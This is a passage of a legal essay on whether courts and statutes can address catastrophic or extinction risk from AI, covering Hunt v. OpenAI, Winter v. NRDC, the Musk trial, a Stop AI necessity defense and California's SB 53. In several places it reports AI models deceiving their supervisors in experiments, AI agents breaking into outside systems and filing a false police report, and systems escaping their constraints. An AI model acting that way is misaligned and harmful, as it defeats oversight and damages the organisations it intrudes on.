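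- **Conflicts of interest.** One author of CERN's main safety paper worked for CERN, and the other was expecting a visiting post there.
- **Fraud.** Johnson stresses that nothing suggests any in the LHC's safety reviews.

Judges are much better at questioning people about their motives than at checking equations. They could, for example, order CERN to hand over internal messages to see whether anyone there had hidden doubts.

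Scientists may also accept risks that other people would not. In 1999, four physicists reviewed the older American collider that Posner analyzed. They wrote that an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of it destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". (Johnson's earlier article said 1 in 5,000, which he has since corrected.) The physicists had other reasons for thinking the danger much smaller, and they revised the paper after another physicist criticized it. Still, particle physicists normally announce a new particle only if chance alone would produce such strong data less than once in 3.5 million tries.

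The weakness of Johnson's method is that it measures how much to trust a safety argument, not how dangerous the experiment is. Almost all experts on a new field work in it, so almost every frontier experiment would look suspicious under the fourth heading. He wants defendants to be able to win sometimes, but he does not say how many failings justify an injunction. A judge should also ask the same questions about the critics, whose papers physics journals had rejected or not published. Johnson thought the odds of disaster "quite slim" and took no position on whether a judge should stop the LHC.

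His method would work better as a supplement to the German one. Once a plaintiff has explained how the harm could happen, evidence that the experts who call the activity safe are not independent would be a good reason for a court to defer to them less.

### Winter v. NRDC and the word "likely"

American law has since made an injunction against an improbable disaster harder to get. The US Navy was training with sonar off southern California, and environmental groups said the noise injured whales and other marine mammals. The Ninth Circuit thought a "possibility" of irreparable harm could support a preliminary injunction if the plaintiffs had a strong case. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), decided about seven weeks after Judge Gillmor dismissed *Sancho*, the Supreme Court called that standard too lenient. A plaintiff has to show four things:

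1. She is likely to succeed in the lawsuit.
2. She is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
3. The balance of hardships favors her.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

The Court lifted the restrictions that the Navy had challenged, mainly because it thought realistic training outweighed any harm to the animals. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that courts had long used a sliding scale and that she did not believe the majority had abolished it. Some appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, still let a plaintiff rely on "serious questions" about the law, but the plaintiff must also show that irreparable harm is likely, however severe that harm would be.

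*Winter* requires a plaintiff to show that harm is likely, which protects courts from Pascal's mugging because judges don't have to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. But the requirement also excludes plaintiffs whose risk is well proved but small. If a company's own engineers agreed that an experiment had a 2% chance of killing everyone, the harm would be irreparable but not likely in the ordinary sense of the word.

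A judge might be reluctant to accept that result. Johnson quotes a 1946 federal appeals court decision about a coal mine that threatened to make the ground sink beneath a railway. The court wrote that a court of equity, the kind that issues injunctions, "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". A plaintiff could argue that the harm she wants to stop is the gamble itself, which is certain to happen. *TransUnion* gives her a little support, because the Supreme Court accepted there that an imminent and substantial risk can be enough for standing to seek an injunction. But the test in *Winter* is about the injury, and a court that read it strictly would ask whether the disaster was likely.

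Judges have sometimes managed to weigh small probabilities of harm. In 1997 opponents of the space probe *Cassini*, which carried 32.8 kilograms of plutonium, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the launch because an accident might cause cancers. According to Johnson, the judge refused after considering quantified costs and probabilities. The judge's task was easier than it would have been in the LHC case, because plutonium is a known poison and the possible number of cancers was finite.

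### From colliders to AI

Most physicists who studied the LHC denied that it was dangerous, but many of the people who build advanced AI say that AI is. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and the median researcher in the survey described earlier put the risk at 5%. A plaintiff who wanted to stop an AI project could therefore quote the defendants' own warnings and would not have to persuade a judge to reject the consensus of a field.

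Johnson's questions about incentives have different answers for AI. CERN's physicists had reasons to call the collider safe, so their assurances deserved less weight than those of outsiders. A company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be speaking against its interest, which usually makes a statement more credible. Kayser-Bril's argument that talk of extinction helps AI companies attract attention weakens this inference, though not for researchers without a company to promote. A judge would also have to ask whether the people who are worried work mostly with others who share their fears, because wishful thinking is not the only mistake a close-knit group can make.

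Another difference is that AI has no counterpart to cosmic rays, which had already caused collisions similar to the LHC's many times. Physicists could see that the Earth and the stars had survived them. There is no similar record of systems more capable than people existing for billions of years without harm. However, unlike the danger from a collision, which depends only on physics, the danger from AI depends partly on what developers and governments do. They can respond to warning signs, but a court that follows *Clapper* will be reluctant to guess whether they will.

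An AI plaintiff would probably fare much better under the German test than the woman from Zurich did. Researchers have published the steps by which people might lose control of AI, and scientists discuss them seriously. Experiments have shown some models deceiving their supervisors, which gives the middle steps support that anyone can check and that the "atto-quasar" lacked. A government would struggle to argue that current science practically excludes a disaster that the median researcher gives a 5% chance. A company could reply that the last steps are still a hypothetical chain, but that reply is weaker than it was for the LHC because no established body of theory rules those steps out.

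A plaintiff who met the requirement of a coherent account could still lose. The state would have to take suitable precautions, but these need not include a ban, and the plaintiff would have to show that the state had done nothing or that its measures were completely inadequate. A German government could point to the duties in the EU's AI Act, and the judges would mostly defer to the government's assessment of those duties.

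In the United States, by contrast, *Winter* would require her to show that extinction was likely, even if she proved the 5% risk beyond dispute and the judge accepted that extinction is the worst harm imaginable.

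## Hunt v. OpenAI: a lawsuit over the future dangers of AI

In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who lives in Hawaii, asked a federal judge to bar OpenAI from offering its products in the state until it could show it had adopted comprehensive safety measures. He represented himself and sued in the court that had dismissed the case against the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. Hunt had worked on AI policy for several years and had tried and failed to introduce safety legislation in Hawaii. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an essay in *Scientific American*, he agreed with a *New York Times* columnist that no level of government had a realistic plan for the risks of AI.

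Hunt made five claims, all under Hawaii law: public nuisance, breach of the public trust, defective design, failure to warn and negligent design. He alleged that OpenAI had sped up its work despite acknowledging extreme risks and had removed important guardrails against misinformation in April 2025. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), OpenAI responded that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, and that Hunt was asking a court to settle policy questions.

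On September 17, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025) for lack of standing.

### "Could", "may" and "might"

The judge applied the strict "certainly impending" test from *Clapper*. The order quotes eight passages from Hunt's complaint and emphasizes their uncertain words. Hunt alleged, for example, that professional jobs in Hawaii *could* face disruption, that AI systems *may* misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and that they *might* affect military infrastructure. The judge thought these harms depended on a long chain of possibilities and were too general to be concrete.

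None of the eight passages concerns loss of control of AI, and the word "extinction" does not appear in the order. The ruling is therefore weaker evidence of how a court would treat those dangers than it may seem. The judge did not mention the looser "substantial risk" test, although the Supreme Court had repeated it in *Driehaus*. Under that test a plaintiff has to describe a probability, and it is hard to do that honestly without words like "could". Hunt might have lost under that test too, since the order includes no estimate of how likely any of his harms was.

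Courts object to speculation even when it concerns the past. In *Thele v. Google* (2026), users complained that Google had switched on its Gemini AI in their email by default, and that it "could have" collected financial or medical details. A federal court in California found no concrete harm. Inside Class Actions concludes that plaintiffs must plausibly allege what an AI tool did, not just what it could do.

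### Expertise and a personal stake

Hunt also failed to show that AI would affect him any differently from other residents of Hawaii. That is a good reason to reject his claims about tourism and inequality, but it would be a poor reason to reject a claim about extinction. If AI killed everyone in Hawaii, Hunt's own death would be a concrete and personal injury. The Supreme Court accepted in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that a widely shared danger can still injure a particular plaintiff. If plaintiffs always had to be worse off than their neighbors, courts could hear cases about dangers to a few people but not about dangers to everyone.

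Hunt argued that his expertise and advocacy gave him a personal stake. He cited decisions of the Hawaii Supreme Court, but federal courts apply their own, stricter rules. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that long-standing concern and expertise did not entitle an environmental group to sue on behalf of the public. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit called a man's computer expertise irrelevant to standing. These rulings make sense if standing depends on injury, because understanding a danger does not make someone more exposed to it.

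The judge in Hawaii also quoted *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a federal judge in California had dismissed a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. The California judge accepted that AI may raise "grave concerns for society" but told the plaintiffs they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". His remarks were about the policy grievances in their complaint, not how likely or how close a danger must be, so *Cousart* adds little to *Clapper* except a warning to keep politics out of a complaint.

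### Stopping one company out of several

OpenAI pointed out that other companies also offered AI in Hawaii, and that Hunt had not claimed their safeguards were better. Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market. He cited *Massachusetts*, where the state could sue even though regulating American cars would only slow climate change.

The judge noted that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries certain risks, but agreed that barring one company would not solve the problem while similar companies kept operating. *Massachusetts* did not help Hunt because a statute had relaxed the usual test in that case, and no similar statute applied to his.

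The comparison with climate change may also fail for a practical reason. Greenhouse gases add up, so a cut by one polluter reduces the total. AI risk could work the same way. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is about 4.9%, and stopping one company lowers it to about 3.9%. But if the danger comes from whichever company first builds a certain kind of system, the other four may build it a little later. Stopping OpenAI would then delay the danger but leave the risk almost unchanged, or even raise it if the others are less careful. A plaintiff would need evidence about which description is more accurate.

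Hunt's proposed order had another weakness, which the judge did not discuss. It would have kept OpenAI's products out of Hawaii but let the company keep training models elsewhere. That might have reduced misinformation or job losses in the state, but it would not have protected anyone there from a catastrophe that began in California.

### The second attempt

The judge permanently dismissed the public trust claim because Hawaii's constitution gives the duty to protect natural resources to the state and its agencies, not private companies. He gave Hunt until October 8 to rewrite the other four claims. Courts usually read complaints generously when people represent themselves, but the judge warned Hunt that he would not get this treatment because he is a lawyer.

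Hunt filed a new complaint and again asked for an injunction. On October 9, the judge ordered OpenAI to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). OpenAI repeated that possible future harms are not an injury and that an order limited to OpenAI would not prevent them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025). The legal press does not appear to have reported a ruling on the complaint or the injunction since then.

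### What a better complaint could fix

Some of Hunt's problems came from how he wrote his complaint, while others would face anyone who brought a similar case in federal court.

| Problem | Could a better complaint fix it? |
|---|---|
| The harms only "could" happen | Partly. A plaintiff can cite incidents, experiments and estimates, but she still has to predict what developers will do |
| The harms are too general | Yes, if she describes a specific loss of her own |
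| Everyone in the state faces them | Yes for a personal loss. For extinction, it depends on how strictly the judge reads the rule |
| Other companies would continue | Partly. She can sue several companies, but developers abroad may be out of reach |
| No statute relaxes the test | No. Only a legislature can change this |

The case might have failed even with better lawyers. In April 2026 the same federal court dismissed the US government's lawsuit to stop Hawaii from suing over climate change. Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the government failed to show injury, causation or redressability. The government's argument required the court to predict what Hawaii would claim and whether it would win.

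Hunt's biggest mistake may have been filing in federal court. All his claims were under state law, and he believed that Hawaii's state courts had looser rules on standing. OpenAI could have moved a state case to federal court, since it and Hunt are from different states. But if the federal judge then found no standing, the judge would have had to send the case back rather than dismiss it. A state judge could then have considered whether Hawaii's nuisance or product liability law covers a danger that has not yet caused harm.

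### Someone an AI agent has already harmed

Someone whom an AI system has already injured would be a stronger plaintiff. Besides the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several incidents that news organizations had reported, in which AI agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database and sent the Philadelphia police a false report. An organization that had to repair its systems after such a break-in has a concrete loss and can ask for compensation.

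An injunction is harder to get, because a past injury does not prove a future one. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers had choked a driver during a traffic stop. The Supreme Court accepted that he could seek damages but did not let him seek an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that the police would probably choke him again.

Many victims of AI agents would have the same difficulty. Suppose agents break into 2,000 of a country's 1 million organizations each year, choosing them at random. An organization that has already had one break-in would have only a 0.2% chance of another in the next year. It would have a stronger case if it could show that agents have a reason to return. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data that agents may find useful, could probably argue this more easily than a library.

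The order would also have to match the injury. After one break-in, a judge might require OpenAI to keep its agents in more secure test environments, but would be unlikely to stop the company from training more powerful models. Better containment could still reduce the larger danger by making it harder for a more capable system to escape.

When the harm has already happened, the parties argue about liability instead of standing. In three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it is not liable when criminals use factual information from a chatbot and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. OpenAI has also raised a free speech defense, which a victim's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If a Hawaii court agreed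 that ChatGPT is not a product, three of the four claims that Hunt was allowed to rewrite would probably fail even if he had standing.

### A state attorney general in state court

A state attorney general can avoid the problem of standing almost entirely. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in Highlands County. Federal standing rules do not apply there, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, can enforce consumer protection law and sue over public nuisances in the public interest. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) therefore did not need to claim that OpenAI had injured him.

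Most of Florida's ten claims concern harm that the state says has already occurred, including suicides, violence, and addiction and cognitive decline among teenagers. In its defective design claim, the state alleges that the defendants themselves believe ChatGPT could cause extinction. The complaint's next paragraph begins "More immediately" and turns to deaths in Florida. In its nuisance claim, however, the state also asks the court to "halt the threat of future harm".

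The state wrote that it was making no federal claims. The defendants moved the case to federal court anyway, but in September a judge sent it back for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Later that month, Attorney General Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). He cited incidents in which AI systems had escaped their constraints and hacked into other organizations' servers, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge (Sutton, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, 2026).

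This request goes well beyond the June complaint, in which Florida asked the court to end deceptive practices and the collection of young children's data without parental consent. OpenAI could argue that a ban on new models is a poor remedy for misleading advertising. It could also object to a county judge in Florida controlling research in California. But these arguments concern the merits and the remedy, which the court in Hunt never reached.

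The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on one official. An attorney general may prefer to sue over harm that voters have already seen, or may not want to sue AI companies at all.

### A right to sue under a statute

Legislatures can also let private plaintiffs sue. In November 2026 four nonprofits used California's Unfair Competition Law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco state court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). One of the plaintiffs is Public Citizen, which lost the tire pressure case.

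The nonprofits avoided several of Hunt's problems by suing five leading developers together, choosing a state court and beginning their complaint with incidents that had already happened. They also quoted the companies' executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who estimated about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". That quotation may help show that Anthropic knew of a serious danger, but it is much weaker evidence of the probability of any particular outcome, such as extinction, because Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes.

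The nonprofits say they were injured because the threat from AI forced them to take resources away from other work. In federal court, the companies would answer that plaintiffs cannot create standing by spending money on a danger they fear. California's standing rules are more generous. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's highest court held that an organization can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if it diverted staff time to respond to a practice that threatened its mission. The nonprofits therefore have a better chance than Hunt of getting a ruling on the merits. They would then have to show that developing advanced AI is unlawful, which may be much harder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include letting AI systems improve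 themselves and trying to build artificial general intelligence.

Plaintiffs in federal court must show a concrete injury even when a statute gives them a right to sue. The news publishers Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI in 2024 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects details such as an author's name and an article's title. They alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their articles after removing these details. A judge dismissed the case that November because the publishers had not shown a concrete injury. They had also asked for an injunction, but the judge thought ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce one of their articles because it was trained on so much other material, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024).

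On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit revived the case by two votes to one. The majority held that the publishers had plausibly alleged a real injury (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*), but it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The publishers complained about something OpenAI had allegedly already done to their articles, whereas Hunt needed the court to predict what AI would do to Hawaii.

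A legislature could use this difference to help people who worry about future AI by giving the public a right to see the results of a developer's safety tests. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue because they could not get information that they said the law required an organization to disclose. If a developer refused to give a plaintiff its test results, she could likewise point to a present injury and would not have to predict a catastrophe. After *TransUnion*, she would probably also have to show that the lack of information had harmed her in some way. If she won, she would get the results but could not stop the developer from building the next model.

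## AI extinction risk in two 2026 trials

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert on the dangers of AI in two jury trials in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026. The first trial was about OpenAI's promises to a founder, and the second was about a chain on the company's front door.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its first years. He later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for turning the nonprofit into a business. By the end of the trial, his main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and he also claimed that Microsoft had aided the breach. Local News Matters reported that up to $134 billion was at stake. Musk also wanted Altman removed from the board.

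Musk's lawyers called Russell to explain why pursuing profit might conflict with safety. Russell had not studied OpenAI's own safety practices. He offered four opinions, and OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude them all. She ruled on March 25 in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

| Russell's opinion | Ruling |
|---|---|
| AI is a powerful technology that will transform society | Allowed |
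| AI poses substantial risks unless people learn more about how it works and how to control it | Allowed |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) despite the risks | Allowed |
| The risks could become catastrophic if nobody deals with them adequately | Excluded |

AGI usually means AI that equals or surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. At a hearing on March 13, OpenAI's lawyer attacked an estimate, which he attributed to Russell, that AGI had a 1% to 3% chance each year for ten years of threatening humanity's existence. That compounds to about 10% to 26% over the decade. The lawyer argued that the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell had only cited industry leaders' estimates to support his view that the risk existed.

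Musk's side probably lost the fourth opinion because of that reply. They confirmed that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own, and the judge held that an expert may not simply pass on what other people have said. Federal rules let experts rely on other people's data, but only to form their own opinions. She also found that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the value of the testimony "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities".

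Neither reason is a finding that extinction is unlikely or that nobody can estimate its probability. OpenAI had called the opinion "speculative and unreliable", but Russell had offered no calculation for the judge to test under Rule 702. She did not exclude the opinion as irrelevant either, and in the same order she rejected OpenAI's argument that Russell's opinions had no bearing on the case.

The judge let another of Musk's experts, C. Paul Wazzan, testify to a debatable number. Wazzan credited Musk's contributions with 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value. OpenAI objected that he had used no accepted method and had cherry-picked his factors, but the judge allowed the testimony because he had explained why each factor mattered and how together they led to his range. An expert on AI risk who adopted an estimate and defended every step, as Carlsmith did, would at least avoid the objection that defeated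 Russell's fourth opinion. She would still have to connect her data to her conclusion under *Joiner*, which was easier for Wazzan because he could start from financial contributions and ownership stakes.

The concern about frightened jurors is harder to remove. Courts normally excuse jurors who have a personal stake in a case, but every juror has a stake in whether humanity survives. A well-supported estimate of extinction risk might scare jurors more than a poorly supported one. However, a judge has to weigh prejudice against the value of the evidence, and stronger support would give the estimate more value.

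### What the jury heard about AI

On April 30, before the jury came in, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again to have Russell's testimony about extinction allowed. When he told the judge the risks of extinction were real, she answered, "I believe you may believe that," according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). He replied that many experts around the world shared his opinion and that "we all could die because of AI". She refused to let Russell discuss extinction or catastrophe, even though Molo was now arguing about the risks in general rather than particular percentages.

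This time, her main reason was the scope of the case. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, adding that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. (The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November chose a state court; see Nagle (2026), *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*.) Musk's claims depended on what OpenAI had promised and whether it had kept its word. A charity can betray a mission to prevent a disaster even if the disaster was never likely, so she had little need to decide how dangerous AI is.

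The judge made one remark that suggests doubts about the science, saying that Russell could testify "to the risks I've found credible". She may have meant that she did not find extinction risk credible, or only that Russell had to keep to the three opinions she had allowed. Her written order does not find that extinction risk lacks credibility, so the remark is weak support for a company that wants to cite her as having rejected the science.

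Russell testified on May 4. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, report that he listed dangers including discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis. He also told the jury that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage. eWEEK's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) also lists cyberattacks and misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. It notes that his testimony did not show that OpenAI had broken any specific commitment. Russell could explain why companies would build powerful systems and how the systems' goals might go wrong, but he had to stop before completing the four-step argument for an AI catastrophe.

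Musk told the jurors about extinction risk anyway. Explaining why he had wanted a charitable AI lab, he testified that AI could cure diseases and make everyone wealthy, "but it could also kill everyone". A founder can properly testify about his motives, but this was not expert evidence that he was right about the risk. His motives were also open to attack. Ortutay and O'Brien report that the judge had reminded his lawyers that he was building a rival AI company himself.

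None of this affected the result. On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The claim against Microsoft failed along with the claim for breach of trust, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. Molo reserved Musk's right to appeal (Gazetteer SF's *Jury sides with Altman in OpenAI case*). Because the verdict rested on timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI abandoned its mission or resolve any question about the risks of AI.

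### The chain on OpenAI's door

A criminal defendant does not need standing, because the state brought the case. A criminal trial is therefore one of the few places where someone might, without first showing an injury, present a jury with the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The activist group Stop AI, which wants a permanent international ban on developing AI, hoped to use a criminal trial this way.

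On February 22, 2025, members of the group chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Several sat down in front of it, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at a local college for more than 40 years. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. When they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain. Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanors: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

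She and her co-defendants openly admitted what they had done (KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*). Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defense that excuses a crime committed to prevent something worse. Under California's standard jury instruction, the defendant has to prove six things by a preponderance of the evidence:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
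2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
4. She actually believed that the acts were necessary.
5. A reasonable person in her position would have believed so too.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

Imminence is part of the first item. California courts have described the danger as one in the immediate future that still leaves the defendant time to consider her options. If a defendant lacks substantial evidence on any item, the judge can keep the whole defense from the jury.

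In November 2025, a member of Kaufmyn's defense team served Altman with a subpoena to testify while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater. Kaufmyn had cited his statement that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". The court quashed the subpoena in December, but when the trial opened she still hoped to issue a new one if the judge allowed the necessity defense (Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*). Altman's testimony might have helped with the fifth item, because a fear seems more reasonable if the head of the company shares it. It would have helped less with the first two, because a person can believe that AI may kill everyone without believing that it will do so soon or that only a crime can stop it.

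Press reports do not make clear whether Judge Michael Begert let the jury consider necessity. Russell's testimony suggests that the danger of AI was relevant to the trial, but a judge might also admit such testimony to show what Kaufmyn intended. An article on the Israeli news site ynet, *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), reports that the jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. This implies that they considered the question, but it may just be a loose description of a guilty verdict.

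The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts, the San Francisco District Attorney announced on June 9 (*Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, 2026). According to her lawyer, Judge Begert then dismissed the business interference charge because of free speech concerns. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service (Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). She began her term on August 14 and is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026).

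Kaufmyn told reporters that she was surprised by the verdict after Russell's testimony. But jurors could have believed all of it and still convicted her. Jurors don't give reasons for a guilty verdict, and if they did consider necessity, the defense would have failed if it missed any one of the six requirements.

They had several facts to choose from. February 22 was a Saturday, and the offices were closed. Locking an office door does not stop a model from training in a distant data center. The protesters could also have made the same point from the sidewalk, as the police suggested.

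Mistake of law might have been a better defense for Kaufmyn. A California appeals court recently rejected necessity in an animal rights trespass case but held that the defendant should have been allowed to argue mistake of law. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case* explains that someone who honestly but wrongly believes that necessity makes her conduct lawful may lack the specific intent that some crimes require. Kaufmyn was charged with one of those crimes, trespass with intent to interfere with a business. Before locking the door, her co-defendant Guido Reichstadter had announced that the group had a "right of necessity" to act. But the defendant in the animal rights case had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that his plan was legal, which is much better evidence of good faith than a declaration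 at the scene. The defense also doesn't address how dangerous AI is, because it depends only on what the defendant believed about the law.

### Near in time, or the last chance

Protesters against other large dangers have had similar trouble. In England, a judge ruled out a necessity defence for climate activists who had damaged display screens at Heathrow Airport. The Canary reports that he found the threat from climate change not proximate enough and the activists' actions too far removed from it. Yet climate change was already causing measurable harm, while a protester who fears extinction from AI is predicting a harm that has not begun.

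Even an imminent harm is not always enough. The animal rights activist Zoe Rosenberg took four chickens that were about to be killed from a California slaughterhouse, but her judge did not allow a necessity defense either (Dorf on Law's *Acquittal, Nullification, and Winning by Losing* (2025)). Protesters do occasionally win. In Massachusetts, people who blockaded a weapons maker to protest a war that was already killing people report that a judge found their actions justified (ZNetwork's *Judge Finds Acts of Civil Disobedience to Be Justified*).

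Kaufmyn believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. A court that judges imminence only by time would probably find that this harm was not imminent, since even a year is a long time in an emergency. The best answer is that a harm is imminent when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass, and closeness in time matters only as a sign of this. Suppose a ship's crew finds a leak that will sink the ship in three days. The captain refuses to turn back, and by tomorrow the ship will be too far from any port to reach one in time. The crew has to take over today to prevent the deaths, even though nobody will drown today or tomorrow.

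Reichstadter made roughly this argument in December 2025. He wrote that the days for stopping the race to superintelligence were "dwindling rapidly" and that nobody knew which would be the last. The German judges in the collider case accepted a procedural version of the same idea when they did not require the complainant to finish her main lawsuit first.

Unlike the crew, however, Stop AI does not know its deadline. If the deadline is unknown, any day might be the last chance, so anyone with a sincere and reasonable fear could use the defense on any day. A court could instead ask how likely it is that lawful action would come too late. Suppose the point of no return is equally likely to fall at any time in Kaufmyn's range of one to three years. If a legislature needs 18 months to pass and enforce a ban, the ban has a 25% chance of coming too late. No rule settles whether an alternative with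 a 75% chance of being in time is "adequate", and for extinction it might not be. But the defendant would also have to show that her crime improves those odds. The Stop AI defendants valued the blockades largely for the attention they attracted. Publicity prevents a catastrophe only if it moves a company or a government to act, so the blockades depended on much the same decision-makers as a lawful protest would have.

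Courts usually reply that defendants could have turned to the legislature. In *United States v. Dorrell* (1985), a man had entered an air force base to protest against the MX nuclear missile. The Ninth Circuit answered that lawful alternatives still exist even when they are unlikely to succeed. It went further in *United States v. Schoon* (1991), where protesters had splashed fake blood around a tax office over American policy in El Salvador. The judges reasoned that because Congress can always change its mind, people who break one law to protest against a different policy can never show that they had no legal alternative.

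That reply is too broad if it ignores how soon help is needed, because a legislature that would take two years to act is no alternative for someone who needs help in one. Washington State's highest court took a less absolute view in 2021, in the case of George Taylor, a pastor who had stood on railway tracks in Spokane to protest against coal and oil trains. It held that when attempts to use lawful means have repeatedly failed, a jury can be left to decide whether any reasonable lawful means remain. Washington's version of the defense also doesn't separately require the harm to be imminent. Kaufmyn would have had a better chance of getting the defense before a jury there, but she would still have had to explain how padlocking an empty office would help prevent the harm.

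A stronger reason to defer to legislatures is that the necessity defense lets twelve jurors decide that one citizen's forecast outweighs a law that binds everyone. Someone who sincerely believed that slowing AI would cause millions of deaths by delaying cures could claim the same right to lock the doors of Stop AI.

This leaves people who fear AI with few options in court. The court dismissed *Hunt* partly because the feared harms were too speculative, and a judge in a case like Kaufmyn's can tell the defendant that she should have used lawful means. Both are reasons to appeal to elected officials instead. After her sentencing, Kaufmyn announced that Stop AI would shift its focus from the companies to San Francisco's City Hall because, she said, "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

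## California's frontier AI law and other statutes that name catastrophic risk

Some elected officials had already acted on the danger that Hunt and Kaufmyn raised in court. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which covers companies that train the most powerful AI models. The largest of these companies must publish how they deal with catastrophic risk and report certain incidents to the state, even if nobody has proved that a catastrophe is likely.

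### More than 50 people or $1 billion

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
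2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the statute, a model's escape counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could lead to harm that meets the death or damage threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists escape and the other causes alongside those thresholds, as if any one were enough. The definition excludes information that is already public, lawful activity by the federal government and falls in share prices.

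The third cause is loss of control, which the judge did not mention in the *Hunt* order. But the law puts an accident that kills 51 people in the same category as one that kills everyone, so a company could plan for the first and give little thought to the second. The words "single incident" may also exclude a gradual loss of human power like the one in Carlsmith's argument.

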